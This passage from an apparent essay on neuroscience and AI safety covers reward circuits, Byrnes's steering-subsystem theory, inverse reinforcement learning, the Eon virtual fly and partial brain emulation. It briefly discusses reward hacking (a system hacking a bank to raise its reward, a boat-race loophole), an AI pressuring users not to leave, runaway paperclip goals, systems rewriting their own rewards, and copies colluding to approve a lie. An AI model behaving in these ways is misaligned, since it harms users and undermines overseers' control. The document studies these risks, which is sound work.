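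Current equipment is far from detecting such a subtle doubt. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded blood flow in the prefrontal cortex of 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or a video-game bird. They used classifiers to distinguish good performance from bad based on these fNIRS recordings. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67%, but it fell to 46% when the classifiers also had to separate poor performance from the worst. A crashing lander is obvious to anyone watching, so pressing a button would have given a much clearer signal. The approach might become useful for judgments that people cannot report that way, but those are also likely to be harder to detect.

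### What text and human choices already provide

Developers who want a model to predict moral judgments can train it on the judgments themselves. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people who decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The untuned models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and never gave an undecided answer. Training on only 3,960 human decisions brought them substantially closer to people on both points, although they still missed some of the finer preferences. This is roughly the kind of improvement one would hope to get from moral brain scans, but the training required no brain data.

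Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended this approach to human decisions in general. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of choices that people made in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the model, accepts that it predicts people's behaviour remarkably well but questions the theoretical conclusions that Binz and colleagues draw, including the idea that such predictions indicate a deeper similarity to human thought.

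That doubt matters for safety because a model that reaches human answers by a different process may give different answers from humans in new circumstances. It is also the best remaining argument for brain data, which could in principle push a model towards the human process. But that would require a close match between the model and the recordings. DeBERTa's best average correlation of 0.273 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in the recordings, before any allowance for noise. Many different ways of reaching a moral judgment could match the recordings to that degree.

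### Knowing a value and acting on it

All these methods train a model to predict something about people, such as which patient they would choose or how their brains would respond. A model can become very good at this without its predictions affecting what it does.

EVR, the accountant with prefrontal damage, gave sensible answers to moral questions but could not manage his own life. A brain scan might have shown a difference between him and a healthy person who gave the same answers. But a model trained to predict the healthy person's brain activity would only have learned that the thought of stealing makes people uneasy. It would not feel uneasy itself, and nothing in its training would stop it from stealing. Likewise, the bread-collecting robot could learn all about property and guilt and still take the loaf.

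Like better vision, human concepts make a system safer if it already aims to do what people ask. Developers can also use a model's predictions of moral judgment to constrain the system, for example by blocking any plan that the model predicts people would condemn. The restraint then comes from the block, which will fail whenever the system finds a harmful plan that the model wrongly predicts people would accept.

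## What models of reward and drive circuits could teach about values

A model trained on brain data can learn what people value without coming to value it. A system's goals depend much more on what its training rewards. In animals, brain circuits supply these rewards, and some AI safety researchers think neuroscientists should study these circuits before the visual cortex or the language areas.

### Learning and steering

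Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has done the most to develop this idea. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, produces little useful output at birth and acquires its knowledge and skills from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of largely innate circuits that supply drives and reward signals. Mineault and colleagues report his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

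An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work illustrates the division between learning and steering subsystems by comparing squirrels with people. Their learning subsystems have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another. Byrnes attributes this difference to their steering subsystems, which reward different things. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals get rewards along the way for food, warmth, play and exploration.

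Both subsystems process vision. Visual cortex learns whatever patterns appear in its input, while the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, responds innately to certain kinds of motion, faces and threats. A digital twin of visual cortex therefore models only the learning side, and even a perfect one would lack the innate reactions that help determine what an animal finds frightening or worth watching.

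### How a reward signal creates a value

Some dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. They fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. A simple learning rule uses this error to update a learned value:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

Here V is the reward the learner expects from some act, r is the reward that follows, and r − V is the prediction error. The 0.1 means each trial moves V a tenth of the way toward r.

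Suppose the act is helping a market stallholder pack up, and V starts at zero. If helping brings a reward of 1 each time, V rises to 0.1 after the first trial, 0.19 after the second and about 0.88 after the twentieth. Now suppose helping stops bringing a reward, so r is 0. V then shrinks by a tenth on each trial, and after twenty more trials it is about 0.11.

The learner followed the same rule throughout. Someone who knew only the rule could not predict whether the learner would come to value helping the stallholder or robbing him, because that depends on the circuit that supplies r. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, make a similar point about the chess program AlphaZero, whose elaborate strategies all grew out of a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

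Rewards in a real brain are more complicated. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain has to compute them itself, even when an experimenter provides the food. Rewards also have many components, such as food, sleep, affection and social recognition, and they change with age, circumstances and how far the animal has already met a need. So r is a complicated function of the animal's condition and surroundings, which a useful model of the steering subsystem would have to capture.

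### Evidence for the division, and its critics

The best anatomical evidence for Byrnes's division comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes they express. Chen and Macosko report that the greatest variety is in deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types many times. Neuroscientists had long expected the greatest variety in the cortex, which one estimated might contain as many as 1,000 types.

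Chen and Macosko think this is because the two subsystems grow in different ways. A learning system can become more capable by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, but each innate behaviour needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway.

This fits Byrnes's account well, but Chen and Macosko did not arrive at it independently. They thank him for inspiring the concept and for helping as they wrote. The thalamus also has a great variety of cell types, but they do not list it under either subsystem. Cell-type variety is also only indirect evidence about values. It suggests that genes specify these regions in detail, but many of the cell types may serve swallowing or breathing.

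The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is also controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes (2026) lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the mind has specialised innate modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network that engineers have trained on one task and will adapt to another. If any of these critics are right, some of what shapes human values may be in the cortex from birth, and a model of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it.

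Byrnes also claims that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. He points out that researchers have found small groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability.

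The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but it doesn't show that compassion or justice has its own drive. People might learn to care about justice from much more general rewards, such as other people's approval.

Research on songbirds suggests that part of the reward function is itself learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected. According to Mineault and colleagues, the evaluation behind these bursts comes from cortical areas that helped to learn the older bird's song. The Asterisk essay describes this as compatible with Byrnes's theory, since an innate drive to copy older birds could have started the process. But a model of the innate circuits alone would contain the drive to imitate, not the standard a particular bird uses to judge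 its own singing.

### Why brain-like AI might not have human drives

Byrnes expects developers will eventually build artificial general intelligence on the same broad plan as the brain, with a large learning system and a reward function. They could choose any reward function, and he thinks the resulting system would by default have motives quite unlike human ones.

He argues that such a system probably needs something like curiosity, and perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to speech, because otherwise it would learn little of use. It does not seem to need compassion or guilt. Some psychopaths make elaborate plans, master difficult subjects and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. Developers could therefore build a capable system without working out how human social drives function, a task that might take decades.

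They could also invent drives that no animal has. For example, a company could reward its system whenever a bank balance goes up. This might work well until the system became clever enough to borrow recklessly or hack the bank. Chen and Macosko describe a simpler AI that found an unintended shortcut of this kind in a boat-racing game, where it scored more points by circling to collect bonuses than by finishing the race.

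This argument matters less if the most powerful AI systems don't resemble brains. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they pick up many human ideas and habits without anyone designing drives for them. Byrnes doubts that such models will lead to general intelligence, but the Asterisk essay concedes that if they do, his theory has little to offer AI safety. The theory may be slightly more relevant than that. As Chen and Macosko note, developers also fine-tune language models with rewards based on people's ratings, so they too have to decide what to reward, though they can collect ratings without knowing anything about the hypothalamus.

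### A drive for company in mice

If developers wanted to give an AI system something like a human social drive, they would first need to know how such a drive works. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has produced one of the clearest accounts so far. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them in pairs for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister. The effect levelled off after five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need for company.

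Hunger similarly involves two sets of hypothalamic neurons, one that responds to a lack of food and another that responds to eating, as The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* explains. Liu and colleagues found a comparable pair in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and quickly quietened when it had company, and the other did the reverse. The more active the first group was, the more contact the mouse sought afterwards.

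The researchers then used light to switch the isolation neurons on and off. Switching them on made mice that lived in groups seek more contact, and switching them off reduced contact after isolation. These results show that the behaviour depends on these cells. However, each test group had only about ten mice or fewer, and all the behavioural work on isolation used females, to avoid the fighting and mating seen in males.

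Touch seems to be what satisfies the need. A model of the circuit might therefore be quite simple, with a need that builds up in isolation and falls with touch, and a reward whenever it falls. Such a model would describe the reward function of a real social drive.

But a drive for company is very different from kindness. A mouse may approach its sister just to relieve its own discomfort, and a lonely person can still treat friends badly. An AI system with this drive might try to stop its users from leaving.

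Mice avoided a chamber where the researchers switched on their isolation neurons, and Chen and Macosko cite cases where electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair or shame. These circuits are closely tied to suffering, so emulating them raises a welfare concern that emulating V1 does not.

### How innate drives could attach to learned ideas

An innate circuit can respond to touch, but human social life also depends on learned ideas. Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague whose work she admires, and feels ashamed. The feeling comes partly from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a colleague, and her genes could not have specified which cortical neurons would come to represent one. So a learned idea must somehow trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes calls the question of how this happens a symbol grounding problem.

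His proposed solution is a large set of predictors called Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in and around the striatum. Each learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or running away, from the thoughts active in the learning subsystem. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.

Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction, first from tickling and peekaboo and later from subtler mixtures of threat and safety. An awkward remark at dinner can then make an adult laugh, even though the innate circuit cannot represent what was said or the setting.

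In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes applies the same approach to the instincts behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. He suggests that the superior colliculus detects simple visual cues, that the amygdala learns to predict innate reactions, and that brainstem signals direct attention and change the speed of learning. He calls the paper a sketch. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gave his examples to illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for, not as accurate descriptions.

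Some evidence supports parts of the theory. Fruit flies, for instance, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. This suggests that even a small brain can train many predictors separately. But the Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, says the theory is far from validated in its details and that testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects.

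Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. He hopes a connectome would help researchers find the groups that matter most for social behaviour and study those first.

### Inferring what a brain rewards

Mineault and colleagues consider several ways to infer the brain's reward and loss functions without first working out every circuit. One is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity best matches the brain's. But networks trained on quite different objectives can match equally well. In one experiment, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well,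 even though the listeners spoke only English and so were presumably not translating German.

Another method works backwards from dopamine signals to rewards. In the learning rule above, the prediction error is r − V, so r is the error plus V. Suppose a researcher knows that V started at zero and that the learning rate is 0.1. If the first error is 1, the reward was 1, and V rises to 0.1. If the next error is 0.9, the reward was 0.9 + 0.1, or 1 again. The researcher can recover every later reward from the errors in the same way.

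Real dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals that depend on the animal's internal state, so the calculation would be much harder in practice. Even then, researchers would learn only how rewarding the recorded events were. To predict what the animal would find rewarding in a new situation, they would still need to know how the brain computes r.

The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It has a basic limitation that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out formally. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation:

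p(R) = π

Many combinations of a planner p and a reward function R produce the same policy π. Suppose a woman walks past an unguarded loaf without taking it. She may respect other people's property and act accordingly. She may want to steal but always do the opposite of what would get her what she wants. Or she may want nothing and follow fixed habits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations of all three kinds can fit everything she does in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which one is right.

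Scientists normally deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring the simplest one does not solve the problem. The explanation from habit is among the simplest, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. The explanation in which she always acts against her own wants is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of both the wants and the planner.

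Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complex than the one based on habit. It has to include all her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate or for wine. So an AI system that looked for the simplest account of human behaviour might conclude that people have no preferences. To avoid this, its developers must add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions already, since they often agree about one another's motives.

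### Whether circuit data would help

Brain data can rule out some explanations that behaviour leaves open. KD, the patient whose strokes took away his drive, never claimed unemployment benefit. From his behaviour alone, an observer could not tell whether he didn't want the money or wanted it but could not get himself to act. His brain damage and his improvement on dopamine drugs make the second explanation more plausible, although the drugs might also have made him want money more.

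The mouse experiments provide similar evidence. A mouse alone in a cage has no other mouse to approach, so researchers cannot use approach behavior to tell whether it wants company. But its isolation neurons are active, and Liu and colleagues found that this activity predicts what the mouse will do when its sister returns. Recording those neurons can therefore reveal an unmet want.

Even a complete wiring diagram would not remove the need for assumptions, because someone has to decide which parts of it represent wants and which represent beliefs or mistakes. For example, we assume that animals mostly pursue what they want, which is modest enough for most people to accept. Without that assumption, we could interpret every burst of dopamine as a signal of something bad and suppose that animals seek out bad things.

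The choice is harder when a person's wants conflict. Someone on a diet may find sugar intensely rewarding and still sincerely want to avoid it. Chen and Macosko argue that many human drives, including those for rich food and social approval, fit modern life badly. Better recordings might show how strong the craving is and how it competes with the plan to eat less. Developers would still have to decide which of the two an AI assistant should serve. Circuit data seems more likely to help people identify mistakes than choose between conflicting wants.

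### Designing drives from what researchers learn

If researchers worked out how the main human social drives operate, they would understand something about how human values form, but this would not give any AI system a particular adult's values. People with broadly similar drives grow up to be generous or cruel, depending partly on how others treat them and what they learn.

Byrnes now considers reward function design a priority for AI safety research. The aim is to find out which rewards, and what kind of training, would lead a system to care about people. The human brain would serve as an example, since its reward function has at least sometimes produced compassion. Mineault and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could adopt the desirable human drives and leave out aggression, the pursuit of power and flattery.

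It may be difficult to separate the drives so neatly, since a desire for approval can make someone both considerate and prone to flattery. Even a well-chosen drive might not be enough to prevent harm. Mineault and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which an AI tasked with making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. They suggest that a drive that weakens as it is satisfied, as hunger does, would probably prevent this. Such a drive would reduce the incentive to keep making paperclips, but a system that stops after a million could still harm someone who got in its way before then.

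Anyone who chooses drives in this way still has to find a safe motivation for a designed mind, which Sandberg calls the "inverse ethics problem." Emulation seemed to avoid this problem, but research on drive circuits can at best make it easier.

### Whether drives determine what a very intelligent mind wants

People who are equally worried about advanced AI disagree about how much this research could achieve. Critics accept that it is probably safe and worth someone's time. They doubt it will succeed, partly because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, which is also why it is safe. They argue that without an answer to that question, nobody can say what a very intelligent mind would end up pursuing. They are especially concerned with reflective stability, meaning whether a mind's values stay the same as it examines them and changes itself.

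A human example shows why reward circuits might not settle this. Suppose someone offers a parent a pill that would end her love for her children and leave her perfectly content. She would almost certainly refuse, because she judges the pill by what she cares about now. In terms of the learning rule, she could increase r by altering the circuit that supplies it, but she chooses not to. Whether an artificial system would make the same choice depends on how it imagines and compares possible futures. That is a matter of how it learns and plans, so we could not predict the choice from a model of the reward circuit alone.

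Byrnes thinks the critics ask for too much. He argues that every generation leaves the world to its children without being able to predict what they will do with it, and nobody calls this a failure just because the children's values might change. He thinks it is difficult but possible to give an AI system a good disposition, and that its makers could then leave many later decisions to it. The critics reply that they are not asking for certainty. They say people can trust the next generation because it is human and shares their values, but have no such reason to trust a newly designed mind.

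The critics have the stronger case on this point. Byrnes's comparison with children relies on the inheritance argument, since children are born with all the human drives and a human brain to learn with. An AI system with a few edited drives would have neither. But the critics' objection applies to any designed mind that can change itself, whether or not its makers have studied the hypothalamus. Developers who have to choose a reward function would be better off knowing how the human one produces compassion. They would still need separate evidence that a system's concern for people would last once it could rewrite its own rewards.

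## What happens when the missing regions are filled in by machine learning

A model of visual cortex or of a few drive circuits cannot act until its developers supply substitutes for the rest of the brain, and for a body if the model is to move. They cannot measure everything these substitutes need, so they usually fill the gaps by training. The inheritance argument covers only what came from a person, so it does not cover the trained parts.

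### How researchers fill the gaps

Even a complete connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Researchers guess some of these values, take others from earlier experiments, and fit the rest by adjusting them until the model behaves like the animal or does well at a task.

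A model can fit behaviour perfectly and still be wrong inside. Suppose a signal travels from an eye to a muscle through one neuron in between. The first connection multiplies the signal by a and the second by b, and the muscle's response is six times the original signal:

a × b = 6

The strengths could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. If hunger adds one unit of activity to the middle neuron, the muscle's response rises by 3 units in the first model and by 6 in the second, even though the models had agreed in every earlier test. A recording from the middle neuron would have shown which model was right.

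Researchers give a model a body by building a simulated skeleton and running it in a physics engine, software that calculates forces and contacts. A controller, often a neural network, turns commands into joint movements. Researchers can train the controller by rewarding successful movement or having it imitate recordings of real animals.

Researchers can also model the brain by training a large neural network to predict the next moment of brain activity from the moments before, without starting from the brain's wiring. Language models learn to predict the next word similarly. If the network then receives its own predictions as input, it can keep generating activity for as long as it runs.

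Mineault and colleagues describe how to combine these methods in an embodied digital twin, a simulation of brain activity, body and behaviour that learns mainly from recordings. Its makers would start with a sensory digital twin, add a network that predicts neural activity and behaviour, and put both in a virtual body. They would then train the whole system further in a virtual world, because recordings never cover every situation. Mineault and colleagues compare this stage to turning a language model into a chatbot. If the makers use rewards at this stage, they choose some of the twin's goals themselves.

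### Why trained substitutes weaken the inheritance argument

Some critics of emulation research argue that every trained substitute weakens the safety case. Unlike a copied part, which may carry over something of the person, a trained part does whatever its training rewarded. It is much easier to reward a part for being useful than for being human or good. Many algorithms can do the same job, but few do it the way a human brain does, so training will probably find one that doesn't. Each gap filled this way then makes the system more capable but little or no more human.

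Training on human behaviour may not solve this problem, since language models imitate human writing well without using the brain's mechanisms.

Emulation researchers could reduce the need for training by measuring more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry relate to what it does, then using those relationships to infer the function of neurons in larger brains. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Critics reply that strength is only one property, and that the changes by which neurons adapt over minutes, hours and days would be harder to infer. According to the report, it will probably never be possible to record individual neurons across a human brain.

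How much a trained substitute weakens the safety case depends on what it replaces. A trained walking controller weakens it only slightly, because people's honesty does not depend on the circuits that coordinate their legs. A trained replacement for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that patient EVR lost, would weaken it far more. For a region-level model of visual cortex to act, its makers would have to use trained substitutes for nearly every system that matters to character.

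Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful about training. They point out that only a small proportion of all possible intelligent systems would behave safely. Requiring a system to also reproduce recorded brain activity, control a body and perhaps match a connectome leaves fewer possible systems, and may narrow them towards the safe ones. They say this premise needs careful examination.

Narrowing the possibilities helps only if it removes a larger share of the unsafe systems than of the safe ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible systems are safe. If a constraint removes nine tenths of both kinds, it leaves 100 systems, 1 of them safe, the same proportion as before. If it instead leaves 100 systems including all 10 safe ones, the proportion rises to 1 in 10.

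Recordings from visual cortex probably act like the first constraint, since kind and cruel people see in much the same way. Recordings from the brain systems that restrain people's behavior might act more like the second, but researchers have far fewer of these recordings.

### The virtual fly

The fruit fly is a good test case because researchers have its whole connectome. In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. A couple of days later the company's chief executive claimed that the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and that achieving this took only the fly's wiring and a simple model of a neuron (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*).

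Two days after that claim, Eon Systems published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not mention the 91% figure. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates certain sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Controllers then read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turn it into movement. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

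The table shows where each part came from.

| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | The connectome, with strengths based on synapse counts and signs on inferred neurotransmitters |
| Electrical properties of neurons | One simplified model used for every neuron |
| Vision | A separate model, built from the connectome and trained on a task, which hardly affected behaviour |
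| Links from events to sensory neurons | Known circuits, with the strength of the effect set by hand |
| Links from descending neurons to movement | A few neurons with known roles, with the strength of the effect set by hand |
| Walking movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Hunger, hormones, plasticity and learning | Largely missing |

The virtual fly lacked plasticity, the ability of neurons and their connections to change with experience, so it could not learn that a certain smell leads to food. It also had no appetite in the usual sense, because Eon's team had connected most of a brain to a body without reproducing the internal states that make a fly want to eat. A real fly responds to sugar differently when it is full.

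*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, points out that the connectome model did not coordinate the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do much of the coordination. Eon's model had none of these neurons. It sent simple commands such as "go forward" to a controller that could already produce a walk. According to the critique, the video would have looked much the same if the connectome had been replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

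Eon acknowledges most of this in its account, calling the visual activity "decorative" and warning against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

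### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained controller could make even the wrong brain look right. They linked the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

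The fly walked realistically with a worm's brain, although worms have no legs and a fly's brain is about 500 times larger. All the learning took place in the trained network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they did not test this, and reviewers asked them to.

Another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. The same approach might not work for a behaviour like visual navigation. A third reviewer asked how anyone would have recognised the model as meaningless if the researchers had started with a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

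That question matters for safety because developers of a partial human emulation would not know in advance which of its parts were wrong, and could not find out from a convincing performance. Carboncopies, which also criticised Eon's demonstration, argues that researchers have to check whether a model's circuits reproduce known biological patterns, such as the rhythms that drive movement.

Other work supports the idea that biological constraints can lead training to the right mechanism. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues published the visual model that Eon borrowed. They built it from the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and trained it on a task. Its predictions matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. Other researchers built a walking controller on the fly's connectome and compared it with versions using rewired or random connections. The controller with the real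 wiring needed less training and performed better.

Training on behaviour can also produce brain-like activity. Mineault and colleagues describe a network that learned to move a simulated rat by imitating real rats. Its internal activity came to resemble that of the real rats' movement circuits. There may be only a few good ways to control a rat's body, so a network that learns to do it well would end up with a solution similar to the rat's.

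These results weaken the critics' general claim that training will usually miss the biological mechanism. But they concern seeing and moving, where physics and anatomy rule out most alternatives to that mechanism. No similar constraint forces a system that plans well to care about other people, since even a psychopath can plan competently.

More complete maps will reduce the need for some substitutes. A male fly connectome that gained wide attention in September 2026 includes the ventral nerve cord, so researchers can now try to connect a simulated brain to a body through the fly's own circuits. Mineault calls this a potential game changer. But he found that most of the public demonstrations whose code he could examine did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. Some trained such a flexible network on top of the connectome that the connectome was "beside the point".

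One hobbyist used the new fly brain map in the video game Doom. According to Gizmodo (2026), damage to the player's character stimulated two of the virtual fly's dopamine cells as a learning signal. The cells came from the fly, but the hobbyist chose what would activate them. Flies also depend more on their wiring and less on learning than mammals do, so a model built from a similar map of a human brain would probably rely more on training.

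### Copies that stay faithful for a short time

An emulation that gets the brain's fast signalling right but its learning wrong may behave less like its donor over time. With no learning at all, it could finish a sentence as the donor would, but it could not form a new idea or remember a conversation.

Even a good copy would soon differ from its donor in detail. Mineault and colleagues compare brain activity to the weather, which forecasters can predict for a few days, but over longer periods they can predict only the climate. The paper suggests judging long-running twins by a similar standard. By this standard, a virtual beaver should do the kinds of things that real beavers do, but it need not match what a particular beaver did the next day.

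This standard is reasonable for studying beavers, but it could miss a rare failure in a copied person. Someone who is almost always honest may still steal a large sum when nobody is watching. Testers would have to create many such situations.

Some people hope to use copies that are faithful only briefly. Developers would save a snapshot of a trusted person, run it for a fixed time on one task, and start again from the same snapshot. Many copies could divide up a large problem, pass on their results and check one another's work. Restarting would erase any change in character, although a mistake could survive in the results they pass on.

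A proponent of this plan and a critic disagreed about how long each copy would need to run. The proponent argued that a person who assigns and judges work is much easier to trust than an arbitrary AI system, but conceded that 30 seconds is too short. The critic thought 30-second copies could not tell good work from bad, so they would have to accept some very bad work or reject almost everything, and then the project would stop making progress.

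The proponent thought a copy that stayed faithful for two weeks might be substantially better than nearly all current AI systems at making decisions the original person would endorse on reflection. The critic was still very doubtful that half an hour would be enough, found five to ten hours somewhat plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. But the critic thought a copy that stayed faithful for six months would be about as hard to build as one that stayed faithful indefinitely. These are guesses. The proponent also admitted that the whole organisation might not be trustworthy even if each copy was.

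Simple arithmetic shows why duration matters. Call it a departure when the copy does something its donor would not have done. If the chance of a departure is p in each second, the chance of none in t seconds is

(1 − p)^t

If p, the chance of a departure in each second, is 0.1%, the chance of no departure is 97% after 30 seconds, 55% after ten minutes and 3% after an hour. For a copy to have a 97% chance of running for two weeks without a departure, p would have to be about 1 in 40 million.

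The calculation assumes that every second carries the same risk and that departures are independent. This might be roughly right if the errors were like random noise in each neuron, some of which might even cancel out. The critic expected whole kinds of brain activity to be missing or distorted, which would be worse. A copy might be unable to form certain concepts, or might feel no dread where its donor would. Such a copy could be perfect for 30 seconds and then fail every time a task required the missing ability.

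Systematic errors would also make it harder for copies to check one another. If each 30-second copy had an independent 3% chance of departing from the donor's behavior, two copies working on the same question would both depart only about one time in a thousand. But copies from one snapshot share the same defects. If the snapshot had lost its donor's unease about deceiving people, a second copy would probably approve the first one's lie.

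## Whether partial emulation adds more to AI capability than to safety

A project to copy a brain faithfully will first produce many incomplete models. AI developers could use those models, or the methods behind them, to build more capable systems without human values. If they did so before anyone finished an emulation, the project would have increased the danger from AI that it was meant to reduce.

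### Brain-inspired AI as the likely first result

People who worried about AI once tended to favor emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. Participants at a 2011 workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, were more cautious. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if designed AI came first, but their collective best guess was still that humanity should not speed up emulation technology.

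They expected such research to lead first to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. The deciding factor was timing, because work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. The organisers admitted that their way of collecting estimates had many shortcomings, so the 14% is little more than a record of opinion. They also accepted that the timing argument counted equally against speeding up designed AI.

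One reader of the workshop's report doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. He argued that understanding neurons brings engineers about as close to building a mind as understanding transistors does. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together.

Bostrom made the best-known case against neuromorphic AI in his 2014 book. According to the summary in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), he argued that a neuromorphic system would be messier than one designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align with any chosen values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation inherits from its donor. Bostrom concluded that even if emulation is safer than designed AI, promoting designed AI might be better, because a push for emulation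 could lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

Eth agrees about the danger and describes it with a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a human brain, its expected safety falls at first because the system gets messier. Safety then rises past its starting point once the system is close enough to a particular brain to have that person's values.

Eth still favours one kind of brain research, developing nanoscale probes that could record how synapses work in a living brain. The probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because an emulation needs that detail and a neuromorphic system may need only general principles. They would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to designed AI, but Eth thinks this matters less than the first effect. Emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on similar science and would probably arrive close together, so a small push could change which comes first.

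Suppose designed AI is due this year, neuromorphic AI in ten years and emulation in twelve. If probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation will arrive in year six and neuromorphic AI in year seven. This reverses the order of those two, as Eth hoped, but designed AI still comes first. Eth's argument matters most if designed AI is slow to arrive, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2017.

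The thirty researchers at a workshop in Oxfordshire reached no consensus on the concern that the neuroscience behind emulation might advance AI without making it safer, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The report says that racing to build emulations makes sense only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the effort would not create other risks.

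### The argument that partial progress does net harm

A critic of emulation research gave the fullest version of the worry in 2026. The critic thinks a finished human emulation would be very valuable, but objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way. The critic counts anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful as a partial emulation, even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron. The critic also worries about the tools for making such models.

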